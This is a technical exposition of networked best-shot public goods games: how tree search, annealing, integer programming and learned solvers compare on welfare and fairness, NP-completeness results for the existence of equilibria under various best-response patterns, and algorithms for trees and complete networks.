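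Best response does so badly on Barabási–Albert networks because, as on a star, a hub has so many neighbours that at least one usually revises before it does.

Side payments reached a welfare of 0.757 on these networks, with 49% contributors. This is better than best response but worse than annealing, even though payments can support profiles with higher welfare than any equilibrium. The payment procedure improves its starting profile and then stops, without looking for a better starting point, so it does not make full use of the additional profiles that payments allow.

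The Watts–Strogatz networks are a weak test of the methods because they are nearly rings. With equal costs of 1/2, welfare on a long ring is 0.784 for random order and 0.833 for the best equilibrium, so even a perfect method can gain only 0.05 over random order. The best equilibrium of a ring with equal costs is also obvious, since every third player contributes, with a small adjustment if the number of players is not a multiple of three.

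### Welfare with unequal costs

Tree search has its largest advantage when costs differ between players. It scores finished equilibria by the players' actual costs, whereas the annealing mechanism of Dall'Asta and colleagues considers only the number of contributors. If a method ignores costs, its contributors will have about the average cost, so its welfare should not change much when costs vary around the same average. Annealing's welfare scores in the 2021 test barely changed between equal and unequal costs, which suggests that Darvariu and colleagues kept the rule of counting only contributors.

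Ignoring costs can lower welfare. For example, if two linked players have costs of 0.1 and 0.9, both equilibria have one contributor. The mechanism always accepts a new equilibrium with the same number of contributors, so it switches between the two players at every step. Welfare alternates between 0.95 and 0.55, averaging 0.75, while tree search finds 0.95 almost immediately. A planner who knows the costs could correct this by using total cost instead of the number of contributors in the acceptance rule. The 2021 scores thus compare a method that uses the costs with one that does not, so they are weak evidence of how well annealing could handle unequal costs.

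The cheapest-player rule provides a useful check, since it uses costs but does not search. It beat annealing on two of the three network models. A calculation for a long ring explains how such a simple rule can win. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding players in order of cost is then the same as letting them arrive in random order, with a player's cost as the arrival time. As shown earlier, a player who arrives at time t contributes with probability e⁻²ᵗ. The total cost per player is therefore

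∫₀¹ t·e⁻²ᵗ dt = (1 − 3e⁻²)/4 ≈ 0.149,

and welfare is about 0.85. About 43% of players contribute, but their average cost is only 0.34. A method that ignored costs and always found the smallest equilibrium would have a third of the players contribute at an average cost of 1/2, for a welfare of 0.833. On a ring, then, the cheapest-player rule beats even a perfect method that only counts contributors.

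The rule does much worse if the network has hubs. On a star with 100 players and the same spread of costs, the centre contributes only if it has the lowest cost. In the other 99% of cases, all the outer players contribute and welfare is about 1/2. The centre is the only free rider in this equilibrium, so if annealing starts there, the planner can pick only the centre. Once the planner induces it to contribute, annealing moves to the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, and welfare rises to at least 0.99 whatever the centre's cost. Of the three network models in the test, Barabási–Albert networks are most like a star.

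### Fairness

As the games grow, annealing finds fairer equilibria than tree search on Barabási–Albert networks. This is surprising at first, because tree search can optimize fairness directly, while annealing only reduces the number of contributors, whatever the planner's goal.

The likely reason, at least for equal costs, is that the fairness score hardly changes with the number of contributors when it is near its minimum. At c = 1/2, fairness is lowest when about 59% of players contribute, and it rises on either side. When the share of contributors falls from 62% to 55%, welfare rises from 0.69 to 0.725, but fairness is 0.829 at both levels.

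Tree search judges a move by completing the equilibrium at random. On Barabási–Albert networks, these random completions probably have about as many contributors as best response does (62% of players). Fairness is near its lowest at that share, so the search gains little by choosing completions with somewhat fewer contributors. Annealing keeps reducing the number of contributors anyway, and fairness is 0.848 when 41% of players contribute.

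This would also explain why annealing has no such lead on the other two models. Best response gives 27% contributors on Erdős–Rényi networks and would give about 43% on a ring. In that range, fewer contributors clearly means better fairness, so random completions guide the search toward fairer equilibria. When costs are equal, a planner could avoid the problem on Barabási–Albert networks by first running the tree search for welfare, then including the resulting equilibrium as a candidate when optimizing for fairness.

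### Running time and the cost of training

Darvariu and colleagues report that the learned policy is about a thousand times faster than tree search. This fits the number of operations, since one evaluation of the policy replaces 300 simulations in a 15-player game and 2,000 in a 100-player game. The exact speedup also depends on how long a neural network evaluation takes compared with a simulation.

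The thousandfold speedup excludes training. The policy learns from demonstrations that tree search must first produce. If the search takes time s per game, demonstrations for D training games of the same size take D·s, and the policy then saves 0.999s on each new game. It therefore saves time overall only after slightly more than D new games. With 1,000 training games, that means 1,002 new games, not counting the time to train the network.

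Tuning requires further computation. The code published by Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), *solving-graph-pgg*, includes separate notebooks for analysing the tuning of the tree search and the learned policy. The experiments took 14 days on eight machines. A firm that wants to organise car sharing among one group of employees would have no reason to train a policy. Training one makes more sense for a planner who faces many similar games, or who must respond quickly whenever links or costs change.

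Training the policy on small networks could let it make up for its training time sooner. If a fixed share of the n players contributes, the number of moves and the number of simulations per move both grow in proportion to n. Each simulation also takes at least about n operations to complete an equilibrium, so the search time grows at least as fast as n³. By this estimate, a demonstration with 15 players takes about 300 times less work than one with 100. Training on small networks saves time only if what the policy learns there also works on large ones.

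### How much annealing the baseline did

Darvariu and colleagues tried cooling constants from 10 to 10,000 for the annealing baseline, and 10 did best. If they used these constants directly as κ, the baseline hardly annealed. The original simulations used much lower values, such as 0.026 to 2.6 on the scale-free network with 48 equilibria.

The constants were almost certainly values of κ. If they had been multiples of the theoretical bound, Darvariu and colleagues would have had to know the number of equilibria in each game, and they considered listing all the equilibria impractical except in very small networks.

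With κ = 10, the mechanism accepts an equilibrium with one extra contributor with probability t⁻¹⁰ at step t. At the first step this is 1, so the planner accepts any change. After that, even if every step proposed one extra contributor, the expected number of acceptances over an infinitely long run would be

2⁻¹⁰ + 3⁻¹⁰ + 4⁻¹⁰ + … ≈ 0.001.

The planner would accept a worse equilibrium after the first step in fewer than one run in a thousand. But with κ = 0.026, it would still accept one extra contributor 84% of the time at step 1,000.

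The baseline was thus practically plain descent, accepting equilibria with no more contributors than the current one and rejecting the rest. Raising the constant makes almost no difference to such a search, so the best result at 10 is little evidence about the right cooling speed. Lower values, such as those in the original simulations, might have done better but would also have taken longer.

At equal costs, tree search therefore matched or narrowly beat a simple descent rather than a well-tuned annealing method. Such a descent can get stuck in any equilibrium from which every route to a better one passes through a worse one. The result is stronger evidence for local improvement in general than for annealing in particular. The code is public and lets users change the methods and their settings, so other researchers could repeat the test with smaller constants and a rule that accounts for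 costs.

### The missing integer program

A more serious gap is that Darvariu and colleagues did not run an integer program, which can find an equilibrium and prove that no other is better. Their scores for games with more than 15 players therefore rank the methods but do not show how far each is from the best possible welfare.

Kapunac's experiments suggest how well such a baseline could perform. In one group of test networks, players have weights between 0 and 1,000 and links have weights of at most 10. Dividing all the weights by 1,000 gives players costs between 0 and 1 and links weights of at most 0.01. A free rider adds only the weight of a link to a contributor, so this is nearly the best-shot game with unequal costs. The table shows welfare calculated from Kapunac's average totals for 100 players on Erdős–Rényi networks. The figures understate true welfare by less than 0.01 because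 the totals include the link weights.

| Average links per player | Simple rule using links and cost | Optimum | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.5 seconds |
| 25 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.5 seconds |

The times are for the solver CPLEX with the faster of Kapunac's two formulations, on a desktop computer. This kind of baseline was already available in 2021. Kapunac also quotes results for three formulations that other researchers published in 2018, each of which solved nearly every network in this group to proven optimality. No times are available for those three.

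For games of this size and kind, the learned policy's thousandfold speed advantage over tree search matters little. A planner who knows the network and the costs can find the optimal welfare in less than a second, without any training. The learned policy may still be faster, but few planners need to choose contributors in a fraction of a second.

The simple rule in the table combines the two rules from the 2021 test. It picks the player with the highest ratio of undecided neighbours to cost, so it prefers players who are cheap and give access to many others. For comparison, one can estimate how well the cheapest-player rule would do on a large Erdős–Rényi network with d links per player on average. If a share x of players already contributes, the next player has no contributing neighbour with probability e^(−dx). With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it follows that a player with cost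 t contributes with probability 1/(1 + dt), and the total cost per player is

1/d − ln(1 + d)/d².

For d = 5, this gives a welfare of about 0.87, compared with 0.895 for the combined rule and 0.923 for the optimum. The combined rule, which considers links as well as costs, closes about half the gap to the optimum and is still almost instantaneous to compute. It would have been a stronger test for tree search than either of the two simple rules.

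Integer programming loses its advantage on larger random networks. With 500 players, about 25 links each and the same kinds of weights, the best equilibria that CPLEX found within its 25-minute limit had an average welfare of 0.980. A local search that uses ideas from reinforcement learning to repair incomplete solutions reached 0.983 in about 14 minutes, and the combined rule reached 0.969 in less than a tenth of a second. CPLEX's bound shows that no equilibrium could exceed about 0.986. The local search also matched every optimum that Kapunac's integer programs established, except for one figure that Kapunac attributes to a misprint. It took less than a second on networks of 100 players.

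The 2021 test therefore stops at a size where exact methods still work well. Larger games would better test whether tree search or a learned policy is worth using, but their networks would have to be dense or irregular enough to be difficult, unlike the networks of nearby players that Kapunac solved.

### Learned and classical solvers for the largest independent set

There is more evidence on large networks for a closely related problem, finding the *largest* independent set. When costs are equal, this set is the worst equilibrium of the best-shot game, so the objective is the opposite. But the candidates are the same, and many methods build them the same way, by adding one player at a time.

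Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared learned solvers with classical ones. They trained each learned solver on 4,000 networks of the same kind as the test networks, which should favour the learned solvers. The learned solvers had up to 96 hours of training on GPUs, and the classical ones had up to 24 hours on a single CPU thread. The table shows the average number of players in the sets that five methods found on Erdős–Rényi networks, where larger sets are better.

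| Players | Average links | Fewest-links rule | LTFT (learned) | LwD (learned) | iSCO (annealing) | ReduMIS (classical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 297.0 | 311.3 | 315.6 | 316.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 907.1 | 888.3 | 934.1 | 950.9 | 954.3 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.6 | 184.0 | 190.8 | 200.4 | 201.5 |

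The fewest-links rule repeatedly adds the player with the fewest undecided neighbours. LTFT and LwD use learned policies; LTFT adds one player per step and LwD adds several. ReduMIS belongs to the KaMIS family of solvers, which combine greedy construction, local search and rules that shrink the network. iSCO runs on a graphics processor and uses random sampling with simulated annealing, but it does not learn from other networks.

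With 100 players and ten links each, LwD is 0.4% behind ReduMIS. With 3,000 players, the gap is 2.1% at ten links each and 5.3% at 100, though LwD's training did not finish within the time limit at 100 links. If learned policies for the best-shot game follow the same pattern, a test with at most 100 players would overstate how well they perform on large networks.

iSCO came within about half a percent of ReduMIS in every row and beat both learned solvers. This supports the suspicion that a better version of annealing could have done well in the 2021 test. It does not settle the matter, because iSCO also uses information about which changes look promising, while the mechanism of Dall'Asta and colleagues picks free riders at random.

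Wu and colleagues found that on most Erdős–Rényi networks with at least 30 links per player, LTFT chose a player with the fewest undecided neighbours in more than 85% of its steps. LTFT had therefore largely learned this simple rule, and its results were about as good as the rule's. Of these solvers, LTFT is the closest to the policy of Darvariu and colleagues, since both add one player at a time and never remove one. For the smallest equilibrium, the corresponding rule is to pick the player with the most undecided neighbours. It would be useful to check how often the policy of Darvariu and colleagues makes the same choice as this rule.

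Wu and colleagues attribute much of the classical solvers' advantage to being able to undo earlier choices. The best solutions departed from the fewest-links rule mainly in the first third of the construction and mostly agreed with it later, so an early mistake does serious harm when a method cannot go back. Wu and colleagues also tried improving the learned solvers' results with a local search. On networks with 3,000 players and 30 links each, this raised the average for DIFUSCO, which predicts the whole set at once, from 413 to 443, but ReduMIS found 493. In the best-shot game, a similar local search could follow the learned policy, swapping several contributors for fewer.

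The results here also depend on which networks are used. On two collections of real networks, one very sparse and the other dense but small, most methods, including the fewest-links rule, did about equally well. Wu and colleagues conclude that these networks are so easy that they can't separate good solvers from simple ones. The same objection applies to the near-rings in the 2021 test.

The results do not automatically carry over to the smallest equilibrium, because some classical shortcuts work only for the largest independent set. For example, if a player has just one link, some largest independent set includes that player. A solver can therefore shrink the problem by adding that player to the set and removing their neighbour from the network. On a star, this shortcut selects all the outer players, which gives the largest independent set but the worst equilibrium for a planner when all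 players have equal costs.

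## Deciding whether an equilibrium exists under other payoff rules

In the best-shot game, players contribute only when none of their neighbours do, and with two-way links a pure equilibrium always exists. Under other payoff rules, some players may also contribute because their neighbours do, and a game may then have no pure equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general, and remains so for many simple rules even if all players follow the same rule.

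### Two games without a pure equilibrium

In the two-player example by Yu and colleagues, A wants to match B's action and B wants to do the opposite of A's. Small differences in benefits are enough to produce this conflict. Suppose contributing costs each player 1/2. The first contribution is worth 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, and the second is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If nobody contributes, B starts. A then starts too, because A's contribution is the second. B now gets only 0.4 from contributing and stops. A's contribution is then the only one, worth 0.4 to A, so A stops too.

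Players can have this conflict even when they value the good equally and only their costs differ. Yu and colleagues place three players in a row with costs of 1, 2 and 3. For each player, the first contribution by themselves or a neighbour is worth 1.5, the second another 3.5 and the third another 0.5. The first player always contributes, since 1.5 and 3.5 both exceed the cost of 1. The third contributes only if the middle player does. The middle player contributes only if exactly one neighbour does, and since the first always contributes, the middle player does the opposite of the third.

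### Why existence is hard to decide

To prove NP-completeness, Yu and colleagues start from the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k players with no links between them. Any such set can be extended to a maximal one, so the problem is equivalent to deciding whether the best-shot game has an equilibrium with at least k contributors. They then add one player whose presence rules out all equilibria with fewer than k contributors.

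This extra player is linked to everyone. The original players follow the best-shot rule and contribute only if no neighbour does. The extra player contributes if between 1 and k − 1 neighbours do, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose the enlarged game has an equilibrium. If the extra player contributed, everyone else would have a contributing neighbour and abstain. The extra player would then have no contributing neighbours and would do better to abstain, so it cannot be contributing in the equilibrium. The original players therefore play the best-shot game among themselves, and their contributors form a maximal independent set. This set has at least one member, so the extra player abstains only if the set has at least k members.

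Now suppose the original network contains k players with no links between them. We can add other players from that network to this set until it is a maximal independent set, and let its members be the only contributors. None of the original players then wants to change, and the extra player abstains because it has at least k contributing neighbours. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original network has an independent set of size k.

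For example, in a row of three players, the largest independent set is the two ends. If k = 2, the game has an equilibrium in which the two ends contribute, but if k = 3, it has none. With k = 3, when the two ends contribute, the extra player joins them, and both ends then stop. The extra player stops too, and somebody in the row has to start again.

The extra player behaves like someone who joins a project only if others have started it and it still needs people. The payoff formula produces this behaviour when the cost is 1/2 and the benefit rises by 1 with each contribution within reach from the second to the k-th and stays flat otherwise. *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game* (Maiti and Dey, 2022) proves that for every rule for how a player responds to the number of contributing neighbours, some benefit function and cost produce it, so it is enough to specify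 the players' best actions.

### Identical players and non-trivial equilibria

In this proof, one player follows a different rule from the rest. If all players have the same benefit function and the same cost, they differ only in their positions in the network. If they are also never indifferent between actions, they all follow the same best-response pattern T(0), T(1), T(2), …, where T(m) is the best action when m neighbours contribute. The pattern of the best-shot game is 1, 0, 0, 0, ….

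When T(0) = 0, nobody wants to be the only contributor, so every network has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Knowing that an equilibrium exists therefore doesn't help a planner work out whether players could ever provide the good. Researchers instead ask whether there is a non-trivial equilibrium, in which at least one player contributes. When T(0) = 1, every equilibrium is non-trivial, so this is the same as asking whether any equilibrium exists.

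An early version of the paper by Yu and colleagues included a proof that this question is NP-complete for identical players. The proof reduced from the problem of finding k players who are all linked to one another. It added M players, each linked to everyone else, and made every player indifferent to contributing when exactly M + k − 1 neighbours contribute and unwilling to contribute otherwise. If the original network has k mutually linked players, they and the M added players can all contribute, because each has M + k − 1 contributing neighbours.

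Yang and Wang (2021), in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, objected that the converse fails. They argued that each contributor in the original network needs only k − 1 contributing neighbours within that network, and that the contributors may not all be linked to one another. For k = 3, an example is a ring of four contributors, in which each has two contributing neighbours but is not linked to the player opposite.

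However, this objection overlooks the added players, so it does not refute the construction as Yang and Wang summarise it. With a ring of four, each added player would have M + 3 contributing neighbours, one more than the M + 2 at which they are willing to contribute. The original proof may have differed from the summary, since Yu and colleagues accept that it was flawed and now print Yang and Wang's replacement. *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs* (Klimm and Stahlberg, 2023) places the flaw in the theorem for players who differ. But the objection concerns only identical players, and the proof with the extra player still holds.

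The replacement is simpler and starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a group in which each member has links to exactly three other members. Contributing costs each player 2. Among the contributions made by a player and their neighbours, the fourth is worth 2 to that player and every other one is worth 1. Players are therefore indifferent if exactly three neighbours contribute and prefer to abstain otherwise. The contributors in any non-trivial equilibrium form a group of the required kind, and any such group is the set of contributors in some equilibrium.

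This proof relies on ties, since an outsider with three contributing neighbours may stay out only because they are indifferent. If they strictly preferred to contribute, they would join and could destabilise the group. Gilboa and Nisan gave the first proof of NP-completeness for identical players who are never indifferent.

### Contributing if exactly one neighbour does

Their proof concerns the pattern 0, 1, 0, 0, …, in which a player contributes if exactly one neighbour does. This pattern fits a task that takes two people and gains nothing from a third. In equilibrium, the contributors form linked pairs, and every other player has either no contributing neighbour or at least two.

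Whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists depends on the network:

- In a row of players, there is one only if the number of players is 2, 5, 8 and so on. If the player at the end abstains, the next one must abstain too, or the end player would want to join, and by the same reasoning everyone down the row abstains. So the first two players contribute, the third abstains, the next two contribute, and so on. The row has to end with a pair.
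- In a ring, the same sequence of two contributors and one abstainer has to close up, so the number of players must be a multiple of three.
- If everyone is linked to everyone else, any two players can contribute, because all the others then have two contributing neighbours.

Gilboa and Nisan show that the general problem is hard by reducing from a version of satisfiability. Each clause has three literals (variables or their negations), and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one literal in each clause true.

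Each clause becomes a group of nine players. Three of them, L1, L2 and L3, stand for the clause's literals and are linked to one another. Each literal player has a partner (P1, P2 or P3) that is linked to all three literal players but not to the other partners. The remaining three players are helpers, H1, H2 and H3. They are linked to one another, and each is also linked to the literal player and partner with the same number.

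If anyone in the group contributes in equilibrium, exactly one literal player does. If that player is L1, then P1, H2 and H3 also contribute. L1 and P1 are each other's only contributing neighbour, as are H2 and H3, and the other five players each have at least two contributing neighbours. L1 and L2 cannot both contribute. Each would be the other's only contributing neighbour, so L3, all three partners, H1 and H2 would have to abstain. H3 would then have no contributing neighbour and would also abstain, leaving H1 with exactly one contributing neighbour, L1, and so a reason to contribute.

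Further players connect the groups. They are linked only to literal players, and they never contribute in equilibrium, because a contributing literal player already has a partner as their one contributing neighbour. Since a connecting player abstains, the number of their contributing neighbours must not be exactly one. Gilboa and Nisan use this in three ways:

- A player linked to all six literal players of two clauses ensures that if one clause has a contributing literal player, the other does too.
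- A player linked to two copies of the same literal ensures that both contribute or neither does.
- To make x and not-x take opposite values, a player is linked to x and to the two other literals in a clause that contains not-x. If x contributes, one of those two must contribute, so not-x does not. If x abstains, both of them must abstain, so not-x contributes.

Therefore, if any player contributes, every clause has exactly one contributing literal player, and these choices are consistent across clauses. A non-trivial equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has an assignment of the required kind.

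### Why monotone patterns are easy

A pattern is monotone if it only falls or only rises as more neighbours contribute. In a falling pattern, a player contributes if fewer than t neighbours do, and the best-shot game is the case t = 1. The potential function φ described earlier shows that a game with falling patterns always has a pure equilibrium, even if t differs between players.

For t = 2, where a player contributes if at most one neighbour does, Gilboa and Nisan give a fast algorithm that starts from a maximal independent set. It works as follows:

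1. Build a maximal independent set and let its members contribute.
2. Go through the other players in turn. Each contributes if exactly one neighbour is contributing at that moment.
3. If everyone is now content, stop. Otherwise, pick a discontented player u, remove u from the independent set, add every neighbour of u who has no link to the remaining members, and return to the second step with the new set.

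Only members of the independent set can be discontented at the third step. Such a player u has at least two contributing neighbours, all of whom joined during the second step. Each joined when u was their only contributing neighbour, so they have no links to one another or to other members of the set. They can therefore all replace u, which adds at least one player to the set. The set can have at most n members, so the algorithm stops after at most n rounds.

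On a star with at least two outer players, suppose the set initially contains only the centre. Each outer player has exactly one contributing neighbour and joins, which makes the centre discontented. The algorithm replaces the centre with all the outer players. The centre now has at least two contributing neighbours, so it abstains, and everyone is content.

Klimm and Stahlberg derive essentially the same potential function as φ, for any t, by treating the game as a congestion game. Each link is a facility that the players at its two ends may use. A contributor uses all of their links and incurs a cost of 1 for each link that the player at the other end also uses. An abstainer incurs a fixed cost of t − 1/2. Contributing therefore has the lower cost exactly when fewer than t neighbours contribute. Best-response dynamics reach an equilibrium after a number of switches that grows at most in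 proportion to n². The printed potential mistakenly adds t − 1/2 for each contributor instead of each abstainer, but this does not affect the result.

If some links count for more than others, finding an equilibrium can become hard even though one always exists. Suppose a contributing neighbour counts as w neighbours when the link to them has weight w. Klimm and Stahlberg show that finding an equilibrium is then PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems of finding a solution that no small change improves. Such a solution always exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general, and a search by small improvements may take exponentially many steps. The best-shot game remains easy because one contributing neighbour is enough, whatever the weight of the link.

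In a rising pattern, players contribute if at least t neighbours do. Yu and colleagues find a non-trivial equilibrium by starting with everyone contributing and repeatedly removing any player with fewer than t contributing neighbours. Removed players never want to return, because the number of contributors only falls. Each contributor in an equilibrium has at least t neighbours who also contribute in it, so the procedure never removes any of them. If nobody remains, there is no non-trivial equilibrium. With t = 2, a ring keeps all its players, while a row loses its two ends first and then everyone else.

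These arguments fail when some players follow a rising pattern and others a falling one, as A and B do in the two-player example. Maiti and Dey prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is then NP-complete, even if everyone has exactly three neighbours and there are only two player types. Their proof represents formulas in which each variable appears twice as itself and twice negated, using one player for each clause and one for each literal. A clause player is linked to the players for its three literals, and a literal player is linked to the players for its two clauses and the opposite literal. Clause players contribute if at least one neighbour does, and literal players contribute unless all three neighbours do.

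In equilibrium, every clause player contributes. If one abstained, its three literal players would also have to abstain, but a literal player abstains only when all its neighbours contribute, including that clause player. Each literal player therefore has two contributing clause neighbours and contributes exactly when the opposite literal player does not. The contributing literals thus form a truth assignment, and every clause player has a contributing neighbour only if that assignment satisfies the formula.

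Clause players and literal players both have a cost of 4. Successive contributions are worth 3, 5, 5 and 5 to a clause player and 5, 5, 5 and 3 to a literal player.

### Why the parity pattern reduces to linear equations

One pattern that rises and falls forever is also easy. Suppose players contribute if an even number of neighbours do, so that the pattern is 1, 0, 1, 0, … without end. Papadimitriou and Peng write the equilibrium condition as one equation per player. Let sᵢ be 1 if player i contributes and 0 otherwise. Then

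sᵢ + Σsⱼ = 1 (mod 2),

where the sum runs over i's neighbours and "mod 2" means that only whether a number is odd or even matters. Gaussian elimination, the usual method of solving linear equations by subtracting one from another, takes about n³ steps.

In a row of three players A, B and C, the equations are A + B = 1, A + B + C = 1 and B + C = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives C = 0, so B = 1 and A = 0. In the only equilibrium, only the middle player contributes.

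Klaus Sutner proved in 1989 that these equations always have a solution when links are two-way. Linear equations contradict each other only if some of them add up to 0 = 1. Suppose the left-hand sides of the equations for some set of players Y add up to 0. Then each member of Y appears an even number of times in these equations, once in their own and once in that of each neighbour in Y, so each member has an odd number of neighbours in Y. Every link has two ends, so in any network the number of players with an odd number of links is even. Y therefore has an even number of members, and the right-hand sides also add up to 0.

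If players contribute when an odd number of neighbours do, the right-hand side of each equation becomes 0. The equations then always have the trivial solution, in which nobody contributes, and elimination shows whether there is another. A row of two players has a second solution, in which both contribute, but a row of three has only the trivial one.

The equations no longer work if the pattern stops alternating. Under 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, players contribute if none or exactly two of their neighbours do. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, gives a network of nine players on which this game has no equilibrium. Five players are linked in a row, and each adjacent pair is linked to its own additional player, forming a chain of four triangles. Under the endless parity pattern, the equations force the middle player of the row and all four of that player's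 neighbours to contribute. Contributing is a best response to four contributing neighbours under that pattern, but not under the shortened one.

### The classification of finite patterns

Papadimitriou and Peng had already determined which patterns are easy on directed networks, and they asked which are easy on networks with two-way links. Gilboa and Nisan answered part of this question and left 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … as open cases. Klimm and Stahlberg showed that an equilibrium always exists under the first pattern, though Gilboa notes that older results in graph theory already implied this. Gilboa and, independently, Klimm and Stahlberg proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists under the second pattern is NP-complete.

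Together, their papers settle the question for every finite pattern, meaning every pattern with finitely many 1s. A finite pattern is monotone if no 1 comes after a 0. For every finite pattern that is not monotone, deciding whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists in a general network is NP-complete, though fast algorithms exist for trees and for complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else.

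The proofs extend hardness from one pattern to another by changing the network. Suppose players contribute if one or two neighbours do, so the pattern is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …. The proofs replace each player with two copies and link two copies whenever the original players were linked. Both copies of a player have the same neighbours, so they choose the same action in equilibrium. The number of contributing neighbours is therefore always even, and only the entries T(0), T(2), T(4), … matter. These are 0, 1, 0, …, so the copies behave like players in the original network who contribute if exactly one neighbour does. With enough copies, the same argument covers every finite non-monotone pattern that begins with 0.

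For patterns that begin with 1, Gilboa uses two copies of each player, which keeps every second entry of the pattern. If players contribute when none or exactly four of their neighbours do, this gives the pattern "none or exactly two", which is hard. But "none or exactly three" becomes the best-shot pattern, which is easy, so the method doesn't show that "none or exactly three" is hard.

Gilboa handles such cases by attaching to each player a small group that always supplies exactly one contributing neighbour. This removes the first entry of the pattern, so for the original players "none or exactly three" becomes "exactly two", for which deciding existence is hard. To exclude the trivial equilibrium, Gilboa builds n versions of the network and forces a different player to contribute in each. The reduction therefore uses n answers to the existence question instead of one (a Turing reduction),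 but a fast algorithm for that question would still imply P = NP. Klimm and Stahlberg prove hardness directly for all patterns of the form "none or exactly t", with t at least 2.

The table summarises the results for identical players.

| Pattern | A player contributes if | Non-trivial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | no neighbour does (best-shot) | always exists, easy to find |
| 1, …, 1, 0, 0, … | fewer than t neighbours do | always exists, easy to find |
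| 0, …, 0, 1, 1, … | at least t neighbours do | easy to decide by elimination |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … without end | an even number do | always exists, found by linear equations |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … without end | an odd number do | easy to decide by linear equations |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, … | exactly one does | NP-complete |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | none or exactly two do | NP-complete |
| Any other finite pattern with a 1 after a 0 | varies | NP-complete |
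| Other patterns with infinitely many 1s | varies | some NP-complete, the rest open |

### Patterns with infinitely many 1s

If nobody in a network has more than d links, the entries after T(d) make no difference. A hardness proof that uses only such networks therefore also covers infinite patterns with the same entries up to T(d). In the proof for "exactly one neighbour", nobody needs more than 13 links, so every pattern that begins with 0, 1 and twelve 0s is hard. In Gilboa's proof for "none or exactly two", nobody needs more than six, so every pattern that begins with 1, 0, 1 and four 0s is also hard. The same holds for longer alternations, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 followed by four 0s.

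The copying argument shows that other rules are hard too, because it uses only the entries for even numbers of contributing neighbours. Suppose players contribute if exactly two neighbours do or if any odd number do. The pattern is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and has infinitely many 1s. Its entries for even numbers are 0, 1, 0, 0, …, which is the pattern for "exactly one neighbour", so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard under this rule as under that one.

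None of these arguments settles the case in which players contribute exactly when the number of contributing neighbours is a multiple of three. The pattern is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, and keeping every second entry does not help because it gives the same pattern. Linear equations do not help either, because an abstaining player's number of contributing neighbours may leave a remainder of either 1 or 2 when divided by three.

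Gilboa lists the infinite patterns as an open problem, along with the classification of games in which players may be indifferent. The infinite patterns still seem to be open, since *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) cites the result for finite non-monotone patterns as the furthest extension of Gilboa and Nisan's work.

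## Networks on which equilibria can be found, and a heuristic for the rest

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but easy on some networks. If the network is a tree, or if everyone is linked to everyone else, a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists, however much the players' payoffs differ. Related algorithms work on networks that are close to either kind. On other networks, one can look for a profile in which nobody gains much by deviating.

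### Trees

A tree is a connected network without cycles. Yu and colleagues' algorithm takes any player as the root. Every other player then has one parent, the neighbour on the way to the root, and any other neighbours are its children. The algorithm passes through the tree twice.

The first pass runs from the outermost players to the root. Each player sends their parent a table of the actions the player could take in equilibrium, given each of the parent's two actions. A player without children lists the best responses to the parent. A player with children works out how many of them could contribute under each of the player's actions. Some children have only one possible action and others could take either, so every number between a minimum and a maximum is possible. The player lists an action if it is a best response to the parent's contribution plus at least one of these numbers.

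In the second pass, the root picks a possible action, its children look up their own actions in their tables, and so on outwards.

Suppose R is the root, with children A and B. A has two children, C and D, and B has one, E. The first contribution within reach is worth 3 to each player, the second 5, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Their costs differ:

- R, A and E have a cost of 2.5, so they contribute if at most one neighbour does.
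- B and C have a cost of 4, so they contribute if exactly one neighbour does.
- D has a cost of 3, so D contributes if A does and is indifferent if A abstains.

The first pass produces these tables:

| Player | Parent | Possible if the parent abstains | Possible if the parent contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | abstain | contribute |
| D | A | either | contribute |
| E | B | contribute | contribute |
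| A | R | nothing | abstain |
| B | R | contribute | abstain |

If A contributed, C and D would too, so A would have at least two contributing neighbours and would prefer to abstain. If A abstains, C abstains and D can do either. Abstaining is best for A only if at least two neighbours contribute, so D and R must both contribute. Therefore, if R abstains, neither of A's actions is possible in equilibrium.

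R must therefore contribute. A and B then abstain, so R has no contributing neighbour and contributing is R's best action. In the second pass, C abstains and D and E contribute. The profile in which R, D and E contribute is the only equilibrium among the 64 profiles. If R's cost were 4, R would not contribute alone, and there would be no equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues let indifferent players choose arbitrarily in the second pass, but D must contribute here, or A would start contributing. Each player should therefore record how many contributing children each action relies on. The pseudocode in an early version of the paper also lacks a check for children with no possible action. On this tree, it would treat A as free to contribute or abstain and wrongly list abstaining as an option for R.

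Yu and colleagues bound the running time by n times the largest number of links any player has, but it grows only in proportion to n. This is because the work for each player depends on their number of children, and these numbers add up to n − 1.

### Complete networks

If k players in a complete network contribute, each contributor has k − 1 contributing neighbours and each abstainer has k. The algorithm goes through every k from 0 to n and asks of each player whether contributing is a best response to k − 1 contributors and whether abstaining is a best response to k. There is an equilibrium with k contributors if three conditions hold:

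- Every player is willing to do at least one of the two.
- At most k players are willing only to contribute.
- At least k players are willing to contribute.

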